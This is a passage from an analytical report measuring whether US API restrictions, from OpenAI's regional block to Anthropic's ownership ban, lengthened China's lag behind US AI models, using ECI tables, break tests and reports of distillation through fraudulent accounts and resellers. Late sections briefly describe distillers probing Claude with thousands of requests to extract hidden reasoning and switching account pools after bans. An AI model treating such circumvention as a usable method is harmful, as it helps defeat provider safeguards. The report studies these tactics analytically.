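With this many yardsticks, anyone can find a lag that suits the conclusion they want. An analyst who wants to know whether API restrictions worked should therefore write down the index and the method before calculating anything. For that question, the following rule seems reasonable:

1. Use the ECI as the main index, because it covers many models from both countries over several years. Take every score from the same dated download.
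2. Compare the best Chinese model on that index, whoever made it, with US models on general sale. Decide in advance how to treat models that US companies have withheld from the public.
3. Calculate the backward-looking lag as a bracket on the day each new best Chinese model comes out, and carry the 90% interval of its score through to the months.
4. Use CAISI's overall assessments as the check, because they include private tests and a fixed set of benchmarks. If CAISI and the ECI show the lag moving in opposite directions, count the result as unresolved.
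5. Don't count a change as real on the strength of one model. K3's interval alone is wide enough to hide a change of two months, so several releases in a row should point the same way.

Analysts can still use Arena ratings, the Artificial Analysis index and the cyber tests to answer narrower questions, if they state why they chose them. For example, an analyst checking whether hiding reasoning traces does more harm in maths and science than in agentic coding should name the benchmarks for each beforehand.

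## Comparing the lag before and after each restriction

Chinese models fell further behind after some of the restrictions, but much of that added lag had disappeared by July 2026, while the restrictions were still in force. On Epoch AI's scores, new Chinese record-holders trailed the US frontier by an average of about four months between September 2024 and July 2025. They trailed by seven or eight months the following winter, and by about five when Kimi K3 came out. The comparison covers only 14 models, and the result depends on which dates, baseline and US models the analyst chooses.

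### Fourteen Chinese records

All scores in the table come from the edition Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026. The table starts with the first Chinese model to score above GPT-4 and lists every later Chinese model that beat all earlier ones. Lags are backward-looking, in months, and bracketed as in the K3 example. "Release day" is the interpolated lag within that bracket, and "day before" is the interpolated lag of the previous Chinese record-holder on its last day in the lead.

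| Date | Chinese record, or *restriction* | ECI | Bracket | Day before | Release day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July 2024 | *OpenAI's regional block* | | | | |
| 19 Sept 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B | 129.07 | 3.0–4.2 | Over 18 | 4.0 |
| 26 Dec 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 133.12 | 3.4–6.2 | 7.1 | 4.9 |
| 20 Jan 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 139.72 | 1.1–4.3 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| 16 April 2025 | *OpenAI's organisation verification* | | | | |
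| 22 May 2025 | *Summarised traces from Claude 4* | | | | |
| 28 May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 141.97 | 5.3–8.5 | 6.8 | 5.7 |
| 25 July 2025 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 144.77 | 3.3–3.8 | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| 4 Sept 2025 | *Anthropic's ownership ban* | | | | |
| 29 Sept 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 144.99 | 5.5–6.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 6 Nov 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 146.11 | 6.7–7.2 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| 1 Dec 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146.47 | 7.5–8.0 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
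| 27 Jan 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 148.22 | 5.7–7.6 | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| 31 March 2026 | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 149.37 | 7.8–9.7 | 9.1 | 8.2 |
| 7 April 2026 | GLM-5.1 | 150.85 | 4.6–6.0 | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 151.00 | 5.0–6.4 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| 19 May 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.55 | 5.2–6.0 | 7.0 | 5.8 |
| 12–30 June 2026 | *US export controls on Fable 5* | | | | |
| 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 157.33 | 4.4–5.3 | 7.7 | 4.9 |

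Plotted day by day, the lag would form a sawtooth, dropping with each new Chinese record. Qwen3-235B-Thinking cut it in half, while V3.2-Exp, which beat the old record by only 0.2 points, hardly reduced it. No later Chinese model in this edition, which runs to mid-August, beat K3. Qwen 3.8 Max came closest, with 156.42.

The lag grew in late 2025 because Chinese progress nearly stopped. Between 25 July and 1 December 2025, the Chinese record rose by 1.7 points, or less than five points a year. From then until K3, it rose by almost 11 points, or about 17 a year, faster than the US frontier's 14 a year. A successful restriction would produce such a slowdown, but the rapid progress that followed is harder to reconcile with one, unless developers found another source of data within a few months.

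The three records between September and December 2025 are also uncertain. Their 90% intervals overlap heavily with that of Qwen3-235B-Thinking, the July model. In an older edition of the index, with data to December 2025, Epoch AI scored V3.2 at 144.60, below Qwen's 145.26. In that edition, no Chinese model was clearly better than Qwen's by the end of the year. V3.2 has since gained nearly 1.9 points, equal to about seven weeks of US progress, because the rest of the index changed.

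### How the choice of day changes the answer

All four comparisons below use the same scores and the same method.

| From | To | Lag at the start | Lag at the end | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July 2025 | 31 Dec 2025 | 3.8 | 8.6 | More than doubled |
| 31 Dec 2025 | 16 July 2026 | 8.6 | 4.9 | Fell by over 40% |
| 24 July 2025 | 15 July 2026 | 7.6 | 7.7 | No change |
| 25 July 2025 | 16 July 2026 | 3.8 | 4.9 | Grew by about a month |

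The last two rows differ by a single day at each end. A year-end report would naturally use 31 December, which in 2025 fell late in a long wait for a clear Chinese record. Journalists, by contrast, tend to write about the lag when a new Chinese model comes out, which is when the lag is shortest. Axios compared the eight-month lag that CAISI had found for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April with K3's arrival in July, and wrote that the cushion "may have collapsed". On the ECI, the best Chinese model's release-day lag fell only from 6.1 months to 4.9 over that period.

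The Artificial Analysis index showed a similar sawtooth that summer. K3 ranked third in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released new models. On Epoch's September scores, K3's lag had grown from 4.9 months to 6.4 by 1 September only because time had passed. The same caution applies to later headline figures, including the lag of six to seven months that Tom's Hardware relays from Epoch for GLM-5.3.

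Averaging the lag over every day avoids having to pick a day, but the result still depends on which US model is used for comparison. The next table therefore gives the average measured from each end of the bracket, as well as the interpolated figure.

| Period | From the newer US model | Interpolated | From the older US model |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 3.8 | 5.1 | 6.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
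| January–June 2026 | 6.6 | 7.4 | 7.9 |
| July–August 2026 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 6.4 |

All three columns peak in the first half of 2026, so the lag was probably longer then than a year earlier, but the increase could be anywhere from one month to nearly three. Most of the uncertainty comes from early 2025. OpenAI released o1-mini and o1 three months apart, and their scores differ by six points. DeepSeek-R1 and its May update both scored between them, so no one can tell when within those three months a US developer could have released a model as good as R1.

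The brackets were even wider before 2024. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after March 2023, while the second-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. A Chinese model that scored just below GPT-4 in June 2024 was at least about 15 months behind. If it had scored just above GPT-4 but below Claude 3 Opus, the bracket would have been three to 15 months.

That long wait also affects the seven-month average that Epoch AI reported for the period since 2023, because the average covers every day on which both countries had a qualifying model, including the period when Chinese developers were still trying to match GPT-4. The average also runs to December 2025, by which time OpenAI's two rules, Claude's summaries and the ownership ban were all in force, so it can't serve as the "before" figure for any of them. K3's five-month lag looks like a decrease when compared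 with that average, but an increase when compared with the average of about four months for the records up to July 2025.

### Open-weight models are a different group

Some reports use the lag of open-weight models as a stand-in for the Chinese lag. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and by four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. That looks like a small increase at about the time we would expect if the restrictions had lengthened the lag.

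Open-weight models and Chinese models overlap a lot now, but they haven't always. In July 2024 Meta, an American company, released Llama 3.1-405B with open weights. On 1 September 2024 that model was between 2.4 and 3.6 months behind the US frontier on Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, while the best Chinese model still scored below the original GPT-4, which was more than 17 months old. The open-weight lag therefore didn't measure China's lag during those weeks. Some record-setting Chinese models are also closed, so the open-weight lag leaves them out. Epoch AI lists Qwen 3.6 Plus, the top-scoring Chinese model for a week in spring 2026, as available only through an API.

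The open-weight figure also uses a more generous test. Epoch AI resampled its benchmark data many times and counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. When it required the open model's central score to be higher, the average lag grew from four months to six. The gap in points also suggests a longer lag. It averaged eight points (90% interval seven to 11), which is almost seven months of progress at 14 points a year. The difference between "four months" for open-weight models and "seven months" for Chinese ones may therefore be due more to how the lag was measured than to the models.

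Epoch AI thinks its estimate may understate the open-weight lag. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones, and US companies don't always release their best models. Both problems also apply to the Chinese series, since most of its record-setting models are open-weight. They would distort a before-and-after comparison only if they had worsened over time. That may have happened in 2026, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale.

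### The smallest effect the series could detect

Epoch's scores for the 12 Chinese records since R1 have 90% intervals that average 3.7 points wide. At 14 points a year, that is an uncertainty of about 1.6 months either way. The US model's score is also uncertain, and if the two errors were independent, the combined uncertainty would be about 2.3 months either way.

The uncertainty in a single model's lag can be much larger than that. The interval for Qwen3-235B-Thinking's score runs from 142.65 to 147.60. Its lag on release day would have been 7.2 months at the bottom of that range and zero at the top, which is just above the 147.51 scored by o3-pro, the best US model at the time. Qwen3-235B-Thinking has the second-shortest lag in the table, and much of the apparent growth in the lag in late 2025 depends on it.

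More models would average out some of this noise. A standard formula gives the smallest change in the average lag that a comparison would detect four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level:

$$\delta_{\min} \approx m\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}}$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of models before and after the restriction, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the lags within each group, and $m$ is a multiplier that is larger for small samples. For release-day lags, $\sigma$ is about 1.2 months. With five models on each side, $m$ is about 3.2, so the smallest detectable change is about 2.4 months. With three on each side, the smallest detectable change is about 3.6 months.

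Those thresholds are very high for a lag that has averaged about six months. Lengthening the lag by one month would be a good result for a rule on identity documents, but an effect that size would probably not have shown up in the series. Detecting it reliably would take about 23 Chinese records on each side of the rule. China has set seven or eight records a year since September 2024, so an analyst would need about three years of data on each side, with no other changes affecting the lag.

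### Testing for a break

Another approach is to let the data choose the date. A simple break test tries every possible dividing point in the series. At each one it replaces the lags before the point by their average and the lags after it by theirs, then adds up the squared errors:

$$\text{SSE}(k) = \sum_{i \le k} (L_i - \bar{L}_{\text{before}})^2 + \sum_{i > k} (L_i - \bar{L}_{\text{after}})^2$$

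where $L_i$ is the release-day lag of the $i$-th model and $k$ is the last model before the break. The best candidate is the point with the smallest error.

With no break, the squared errors of the 14 lags add up to 30.9. The break that reduces this total most falls between Qwen3-235B-Thinking (25 July 2025) and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (29 September 2025). It cuts the total to 14.5, and the average lag is 4.2 months before it and 6.5 months after. The break would be statistically significant under the usual version of the test, even after allowing for the search over dates.

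There are three reasons to doubt the result. The test assumes that the lags are independent, but V3.2-Exp, Kimi K2 Thinking and V3.2 all fall between the same two US models, so their lags are close to one measurement repeated on three later dates. The result also depends on interpolation. If each lag is instead measured from the older of the two US models on either side, the step shrinks from 2.3 months to 1.5 and would no longer be significant under the usual test. A permanent step also fits the series poorly, because by K3 the lag had returned most of the way to its earlier average.

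The date of the change is also uncertain. A break right after R1 or right after V3.2-Exp fits almost as well as the best-fitting break, so the change could have come at any time between January and November 2025. Organisation verification, the summaries of Claude's traces and the ownership ban all fall within those ten months.

Even a large break in a trend can be hard to date, as Epoch AI's work on the US frontier shows. Epoch AI found that progress on the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024. Progress on METR's time horizon, which tracks how long a task AI models can complete, sped up by 40% that October. In its September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI started the faster trend with the first reasoning models, in September 2024. Researchers with far more data thus place what may be the same near-doubling of speed up to six months apart. The three restrictions of 2025 took effect within five months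 of one another, and any effect on the lag would be much smaller than a doubling.

scaling01 names a different turning point. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 found that measured progress had been faster for Chinese developers than for American ones since some time between August and October 2025. That is when the ECI series shows Chinese models starting to fall back. scaling01 offers distillation as one possible reason for the faster progress, along with tuning to visible benchmarks and plain luck. If the acceleration did come from distillation, it began just as the restrictions were accumulating.

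### Why the overlapping rules can't be separated

An analyst might hope that a regression would give each restriction its own share of the change. The model would be

$$L_i = a + b_V V_i + b_S S_i + b_O O_i + e_i$$

where $V_i$ is 1 if model $i$ came out late enough for organisation verification to have affected it and 0 if not. $S_i$ does the same for Claude's summaries and $O_i$ for the ownership ban. The coefficients $b$ are the effects in months, $a$ is the average lag before any of the three could matter, and $e_i$ is the error.

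With the six-month delay proposed earlier, $V$ switches on from 16 October 2025 and $S$ from 22 November. Only Kimi K2 Thinking came out between those dates, so the estimated effect of verification is just its lag minus the average lag of earlier models. The table shows the results for three assumed delays.

| Delay between data collection and release | Verification | Claude's summaries | Ownership ban |
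|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | −0.5 | +3.0 | −0.5 |
| 6 months | +2.4 | +0.4 | −1.2 |
| 9 months | +1.9 | −0.6 | −1.6 |

The regression attributes the longer lag to the summaries when the delay is three months, but to verification when it is six. In every row, the ownership ban appears to have helped Chinese developers, which is hard to believe. The three rules arrived at almost the same time, so the regression can't reliably separate their effects, and these numbers aren't evidence about any of them. More releases won't solve the problem, because every future model will come out with all three rules in force unless a provider drops one.

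Comparing developers that relied on Claude with those that relied on GPT wouldn't reveal much more in this series. The record-setting models come from only four developers: DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, which appears once. Each developer's sequence of models is too short to show a change of two or three months in the lag.

### What the series shows for each restriction

The next table shows the average release-day lag before and after each rule for all three delays, with the number of models in brackets. For the 2025 rules, the "before" period starts in September 2024. Every "after" period ends with K3.

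| Restriction | Before | After, 3-month delay | After, 6-month delay | After, 9-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional block, July 2024 | About 14 or more (2) | 5.8 (13) | 5.9 (12) | 6.1 (11) |
| Organisation verification, April 2025 | 3.8 (3) | 6.2 (10) | 6.5 (8) | 6.3 (6) |
| Claude's summaries, May 2025 | 3.8 (3) | 6.5 (9) | 6.5 (7) | 6.1 (5) |
| Ownership ban, September 2025 | 4.2 (5) | 6.3 (6) | 6.1 (5) | 4.9 (1) |

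The lag fell steeply after OpenAI's regional block. The Chinese models that set records in May and June 2024 both scored below GPT-4, but Qwen2.5-72B passed it within three months of the block. This is weak evidence of the block's effect, because Chinese models were already close to GPT-4's score and needed only a small improvement to pass a model that had held the top score for a year. The series does rule out the claim that the lag grew after OpenAI cut off Chinese traffic.

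The evidence for a longer lag is strongest for organisation verification, after which the lag was about two and a half months longer with any of the three delays. But the baseline consists of three models, among them R1, whose lag could be anywhere from one month to four. If the baseline also included the two records from before the regional block, its average would be at least eight months, and verification would appear to have shortened the lag. R1-0528 also weakens the case for verification, because it already had a lag of 5.7 months when it came out six weeks after verification began, probably too soon for its training data to have been affected.

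The before-and-after comparison for the summaries of Claude's traces uses exactly the same baseline as the one for verification and nearly the same later models, so the effects of the two restrictions can't be separated in this series. Google also switched Gemini to summaries in 2025, which adds another change with no precise date.

Whether the lag grew after the ownership ban depends on the period used for comparison. The five records from March 2026 onwards had an average lag of 6.1 months, compared with 4.2 months in the year before the ban and 7.2 months for the three records from November 2025 to January 2026. The lag started to grow before training data collected under the ban could have reached a finished model, and it shrank during the months when the ban's effect should have appeared. The series therefore provides little evidence that the ban caused the growth, though the lag might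 have shrunk faster without it.

The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 had no visible effect on the lag. K3 came out 15 days after Anthropic restored Fable 5 and reduced the lag by almost three months.

Other measurements differ on how the lag changed. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI saw the gap widening when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026, while the gap on the Artificial Analysis index had stayed fairly steady. CAISI's result fits the ECI, where the lag that spring was longer than at the start of 2025. Its later assessment of GLM-5.2, about six months behind, also fits the recovery. UK AISI's cyber tests show a shorter lag for the full year. NDTV reports that the institute put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind in 2026, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Those tests are weaker evidence here than the two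 broad measures because they cover only one field, in which US companies also restrict their own models' answers.

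## Checking whether access really fell

Chinese developers were still using US models very heavily in the summer of 2026, when all the lasting restrictions described above were in force. Anthropic's figures for that spring and summer total about 190 million exchanges with Claude by five Chinese companies. If developers kept getting what they needed, the restrictions can't have lengthened the lag. But the figures don't show whether use was rising or falling.

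### What Anthropic reported in February, June and September

Anthropic published its first figures in February 2026. In June, ahead of a hearing on AI, it wrote to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, who lead the Senate Banking Committee (Euronext, 2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives the fullest account. Each daily average in the table is the total divided by the number of days in the period.

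| Disclosed | Developer | Period | Exchanges | Average per day | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 | – | About 24,000 for all three developers |
| February | Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million | – | As above |
| February | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million | – | As above |
| June | Alibaba | 22 April–5 June | Over 28.8 million | 640,000 | Almost 25,000 |
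| September | Alibaba | May–July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main pools |
| September | Moonshot | May–July | Over 23 million | 250,000 | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 | Not given |
| September | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 | 273 in one ten-day campaign |
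| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 | Over 1,500 |

The total of 190 million is the sum of the five September counts. Adding the June figure would count some of Alibaba's use twice.

The two figures for Alibaba are hard to reconcile. The periods share 36 days, from 1 May to 5 June. Even if every exchange in the June letter took place on those days, Alibaba would have had to make another 122 million exchanges in the following 56 days, or about 2.2 million a day. That is possible, because Anthropic puts the campaign's peak at nearly 3 million a day, but it would mean that Alibaba's daily use more than tripled just as Anthropic was complaining about it to the Senate.

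Anthropic may instead have linked more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after June. By September it had traced Alibaba's use to two main pools of accounts, and it says that when it banned the first, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. If investigators had not yet connected one of those pools to Alibaba in June, the letter would have left out that pool's traffic. The September report doesn't explain the difference and gives no total number of accounts to compare with the 25,000 in the letter.

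Many of these exchanges did not produce a new training example. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in ten days of June, and says Zhipu used most of them to clean up material it had already distilled. Alibaba had Claude help build its training infrastructure. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own. Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, or about 30,000 a day, a small part of its average of 250,000 exchanges a day. The totals are therefore a better measure of access to Claude than of distillation.

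### Why a higher count may not mean more use

A provider can count only the unauthorised use it detects. Total use by Chinese developers is

$$U = A + \frac{D}{d}$$

where $A$ is use by customers the provider knowingly serves, $D$ is the unauthorised use it detects, and $d$ is the share of unauthorised use it detects. Anthropic publishes figures for $D$, but outsiders don't know $A$ or $d$.

The number of fraudulent exchanges Anthropic reports could rise even if total Chinese use fell. Suppose that before Anthropic's ownership ban, Chinese-owned subsidiaries lawfully made 300 million exchanges a quarter, and other Chinese users made 100 million through fraudulent accounts. If Anthropic detected 10% of the fraudulent exchanges, it would report 10 million. Suppose that after the ban all use was fraudulent and came to 250 million exchanges a quarter, of which Anthropic detected 60%. It would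 then report 150 million, fifteen times as many as before, although total use had fallen by more than a third.

Those numbers are invented, but both changes probably happened to some degree. Anthropic expected the ban to cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, so $A$ must have been substantial. Detection has also improved. Anthropic says that it strengthened its tools for recognising distillation when it launched Fable 5, and that it now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one by one.

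The counts still give a minimum, since better detection only reveals traffic that occurred. If Anthropic attributed the traffic correctly, these companies obtained nearly 190 million answers from Claude between May and July 2026, eight to eleven months after the ownership ban. Anthropic says its own distillation experiments produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. If so, it could have blocked much of the traffic without greatly reducing what the student models gained.

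Anthropic has an interest in publishing large numbers. Osmonbekov (2026) wrote in Fortune that Anthropic wanted government protection against Alibaba and other Chinese companies, and that existing export controls don't cover large-scale unauthorised distillation. In its letter to the senators, Anthropic argued that distillation would help China reach the capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview. On the other hand, the same numbers are evidence that Anthropic's defences failed to block many exchanges. Any exaggeration would have to be enormous to change the answer, because a tenth of the reported total would still be 19 million exchanges.

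People outside the company agree that distillation is happening. Toner (2026), who researches US–China competition in AI and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, told the Senate in April that there is strong evidence that Chinese companies are using it to extract capabilities from American models.

### The US agencies' advisory and the replies

The NSA, the FBI and CISA published their joint advisory on 8 September 2026. Its dates are useful because it covers OpenAI, Google and xAI as well as Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies say DeepSeek has run organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024. They say Moonshot used Claude and GPT from mid-2025, Alibaba used Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025, and StepFun ran a campaign from late 2025 into early 2026. They also say Z.ai had taken billions of tokens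 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026.

OpenAI released GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 after it introduced organisation verification. If the agencies are right, verification did not stop Alibaba or Z.ai from accessing those models. OpenAI was still selling to Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary in July 2026, so Alibaba may not have needed a false identity.

The agencies give much vaguer totals than Anthropic. MeriTalk reports billions of tokens across millions of interactions since at least late 2024, which can't show whether use fell after any particular rule. The advisory may also rely partly on the providers' own data, so it may not be fully independent confirmation. According to the advisory, operators automatically switched to another route when a provider blocked the one they were using, which fits Anthropic's account of Alibaba.

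The agencies also recommend that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. A developer treated this way would have as much access as before but would get worse training data. This loss would not show up in traffic counts, and the developer might not notice it.

None of the six companies responded to The Next Web's requests for comment, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to questions about the June letter. Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang called the advisory's allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The embassy had already called a White House memo in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

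Chinese officials responded differently in private. At meetings in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, a US official told Reuters. They made no firm commitments. None of these replies includes a competing figure for how much the companies used US models.

### What Chinese documents record

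Reuters found evidence that does not depend on American providers. The Straits Times reported in November 2026 that Reuters had reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The documents describe distillation spreading from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Companies have written software to automate it and employ specialists to prepare the training material.

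The Shanghai Jiao Tong University paper from November 2024, described earlier, is the clearest evidence about a particular rule, OpenAI's regional block. Its researchers trained on answers from o1, which OpenAI first released in September 2024, two months after the block took effect, so they must have obtained those answers while it was in force. The paper doesn't show that they broke any rule, since Microsoft was still selling OpenAI's models in China that summer.

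Other examples are harder to date. In April 2025 Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the material, then used it to train smaller Qwen models. In February 2026 researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described having GPT-4o plan how several AI agents should divide up programming problems. GPT-4 was released in 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024, so the researchers could have collected some of this output before the block.

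One paper from 2026 still used GPT-4o. OpenAI's identity check applied to newer models, so the researchers may not have had access to them. They may equally have chosen an older model because it was cheap and good enough, or started the project long before they published. The student models in these papers were mostly small, and people who publish their methods are probably not the ones running the largest campaigns. The documents show that access continued, but not how much access the frontier developers had.

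Fear of sanctions may also lead developers to use foreign models less. One person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that Chinese AI companies had recently asked the industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection of training data.

### Who buys from resellers, and at what price

Chinese users call resellers of US models "transfer stations". Qian (2026), writing for the newsletter ChinaTalk, found that most of their customers are not involved in frontier AI. University professors, students, software companies and hobbyists buy from them, and so do smaller resellers who repackage access for individuals. Customers pay in renminbi through WeChat or Alipay. Community lists rank the better-known services by current price and uptime, while many small ones appear and disappear.

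The market is also large enough to supply a serious distillation campaign. In February, Anthropic described a single network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated requests. In September, it found that some accounts Alibaba used had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

Buying access through a transfer station usually costs much less than buying it from Anthropic. Qian reports that one renminbi typically buys tokens with a list price of one dollar. At about seven renminbi to the dollar, that is a discount of about 86%, within the 70% to 90% she gives as the usual range. A Chinese warning about transfer stations, translated by Sinocism, also says they can cost less than the official price.

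Resellers can charge so little partly because they exploit discounts and flat-rate subscriptions, and because some of their accounts were bought with stolen cards. Some also substitute cheaper models, or may sell their customers' conversations.

Qian dates Anthropic's identity checks to April 2026. If the checks had made accounts scarce, these prices should have risen, but buyers were still getting large discounts when she wrote, not long after the checks began. She gives no comparable earlier price, so the discounts might have been even larger before the checks. It may also have been too soon for the checks to affect supply.

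Resellers can keep every request and answer they pass on, and the records of coding sessions would make good training data for a developer without its own access to Claude. Qian could not verify claims that resellers were systematically selling these records. She did find datasets of Claude's reasoning online with no clear origin.

Anthropic has since said that SenseTime bought such transcripts from data vendors. It also accused MiniMax of using a shell company to run a reseller that offers only Anthropic and OpenAI models, and inferred that MiniMax wanted the conversations for training. If this trade is real, the conversations of any ordinary transfer station customer could become training data, and blocking a developer's own accounts would not stop it from getting them.

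### Whether buyers get the model they paid for

Two audits found that resellers often deliver something different from the official model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 services used in 187 academic papers, mostly by authors at institutions in places with restricted access, such as China. The researchers bought access from three popular services and tested 24 combinations of service and advertised model. They compared the answers with those of known models, a technique called fingerprinting.

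Eleven of the 24 looked like a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the advertised model but differed noticeably from the official version. The fingerprinting was right 96% of the time when tested on models whose identity was known.

The 45.83% figure overstates the problem for a developer that wants to learn from US models. Six of the 24 combinations were for DeepSeek models, and four of those failed. Seven of the 18 for US models failed, but in four of those seven the buyer apparently got a newer or stronger model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini. The other three looked like downgrades. Two of them were for GPT-5, the strongest OpenAI model in the test, but their answers looked most like those of GLM-4-9B, a small model from Zhipu. A Chinese developer that trained on those answers would have been learning from a weak Chinese model.

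Answers can be bad even if the fingerprint matches. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on a medical exam through Google's own API and about 37% through each of the three resellers, though its fingerprint matched at all three. On the maths competition AIME 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40 percentage points lower through one reseller than through Google. Changed settings could explain such differences, but the audit does not establish the cause. A developer that checks the answers would discard many of the wrong ones, so in maths the main loss would be the discarded answers, but errors in medicine or law are harder to spot.

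Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested newer models. They put a set of knowledge questions to 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both, and compared the answers with official ones from the same period. The answers differed significantly for at least one model at seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the official price, and at two of the ten that charged the same or more. A gap that large between the two groups would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the link between a low price and poor quality is plausible but not firmly established. The test can't identify which model actually answered.

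Quality also changed over time. When Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 pairs of reseller and model, seven pairs had either started or stopped differing from the official answers. A developer would therefore have to keep checking its supplier. It might also have to find a new one at short notice, as four of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues identified had closed by the time their paper was finished.

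Some resellers also reported far more usage than the official API did for the same request. Wu and colleagues found five that added between 4,200 and 60,000 input tokens. They could check charges at six services. One of those six was adding tokens, and it billed for them. An extra 4,200 tokens would lengthen a 100,000-token coding request by about 4%, but would make a 1,000-token request more than five times as long.

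Fakes and padded bills raise the real price. As a share of the official price, the cost of one genuine answer is

$$c = \frac{r\,(1+s)}{g}$$

where $r$ is the reseller's price as a share of the official one, $s$ is the padding as a share of the honest bill, and $g$ is the share of answers that really come from the advertised model. Suppose a reseller charges 20% of the official price, pads bills by half and sends 60% of requests to the right model. Each genuine answer then costs 50% of the official price, which is still a bargain. The developer also has to work out which answers are genuine, and if it can't, 40% of its training data comes from some other model.

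Neither audit measured what a large Chinese developer receives. Wu and colleagues sent all their requests from the United States and chose services with an English interface that took credit cards or PayPal, so they missed much of the market Qian describes. Zhang and colleagues tested only three services. A company making a million requests a day could probably negotiate better terms than an individual, test its suppliers continually, or set up its own reseller, as MiniMax allegedly did.

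### Lost access, higher prices or lower quality

The evidence of continued use differs by rule, as does the most likely harm to a distiller.

| Restriction | Evidence of use afterwards | Likely effect on a determined distiller |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's regional block | Published training data from o1; the agencies' account of DeepSeek's campaigns | Very little |
| OpenAI's organisation verification | The agencies' accounts of Alibaba using GPT-5 and Z.ai using GPT-5.5 | More trouble obtaining accounts, at an unknown cost |
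| Summaries of Claude's traces | Anthropic's reports that several developers recovered hidden reasoning | Lower quality for developers that could not recover it |
| Anthropic's ownership ban | About 190 million detected exchanges | Loss of lawful purchase, and a move to less reliable suppliers |
| Claude identity checks | Alibaba's 151 million exchanges; continued discounts at resellers | Unclear, since there are no earlier prices to compare |

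None of these rules appears to have removed access to Claude or GPT before the autumn of 2026, and there is no evidence that they pushed the price above the official price. A company that had bought Claude through a foreign subsidiary may have paid less per token after the ownership ban, though it took on legal risk and the work of checking what it received.

The restrictions have most plausibly hurt Chinese developers by lowering the quality of the model outputs they get, because providers summarise reasoning traces and resellers substitute other models. The largest developers have ways around both problems, but these workarounds aren't fully reliable. Anthropic describes one company that sent more than 12,000 test requests to find out which would make Claude reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the ones that worked in a larger campaign.

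Limits on the models themselves seem to have worked better than rules about customers. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it does not sell to the public, though it could have missed some. It says Zhipu tried and failed to distil Fable's cybersecurity skills, then turned to Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model, whose safeguards it considered weaker.

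Access may have become harder later in 2026, when providers blocked more aggressively. The Information reported in December that developers were turning to Gemini because Google's rivals had cracked down, which suggests that it did. But the lag on the ECI was longest between late 2025 and the spring of 2026. MiniMax had made 13 million exchanges with Claude by February, and the agencies say Alibaba and StepFun were running their campaigns that winter. A crackdown that began to work in the autumn would have come too late to explain why Chinese models had fallen further behind by the spring.

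## Estimating what the loss of a US teacher costs

A Chinese developer that can no longer train on Claude or GPT can switch to the best replacement, so a restriction sets it back only by the difference between the two. That difference is probably small for most skills and larger for the few where US models are clearly ahead, such as research-level physics. Nobody has measured this difference for a frontier model, and well-informed people disagree about whether distillation explains most of China's catch-up or very little of it.

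### Open-weight teachers

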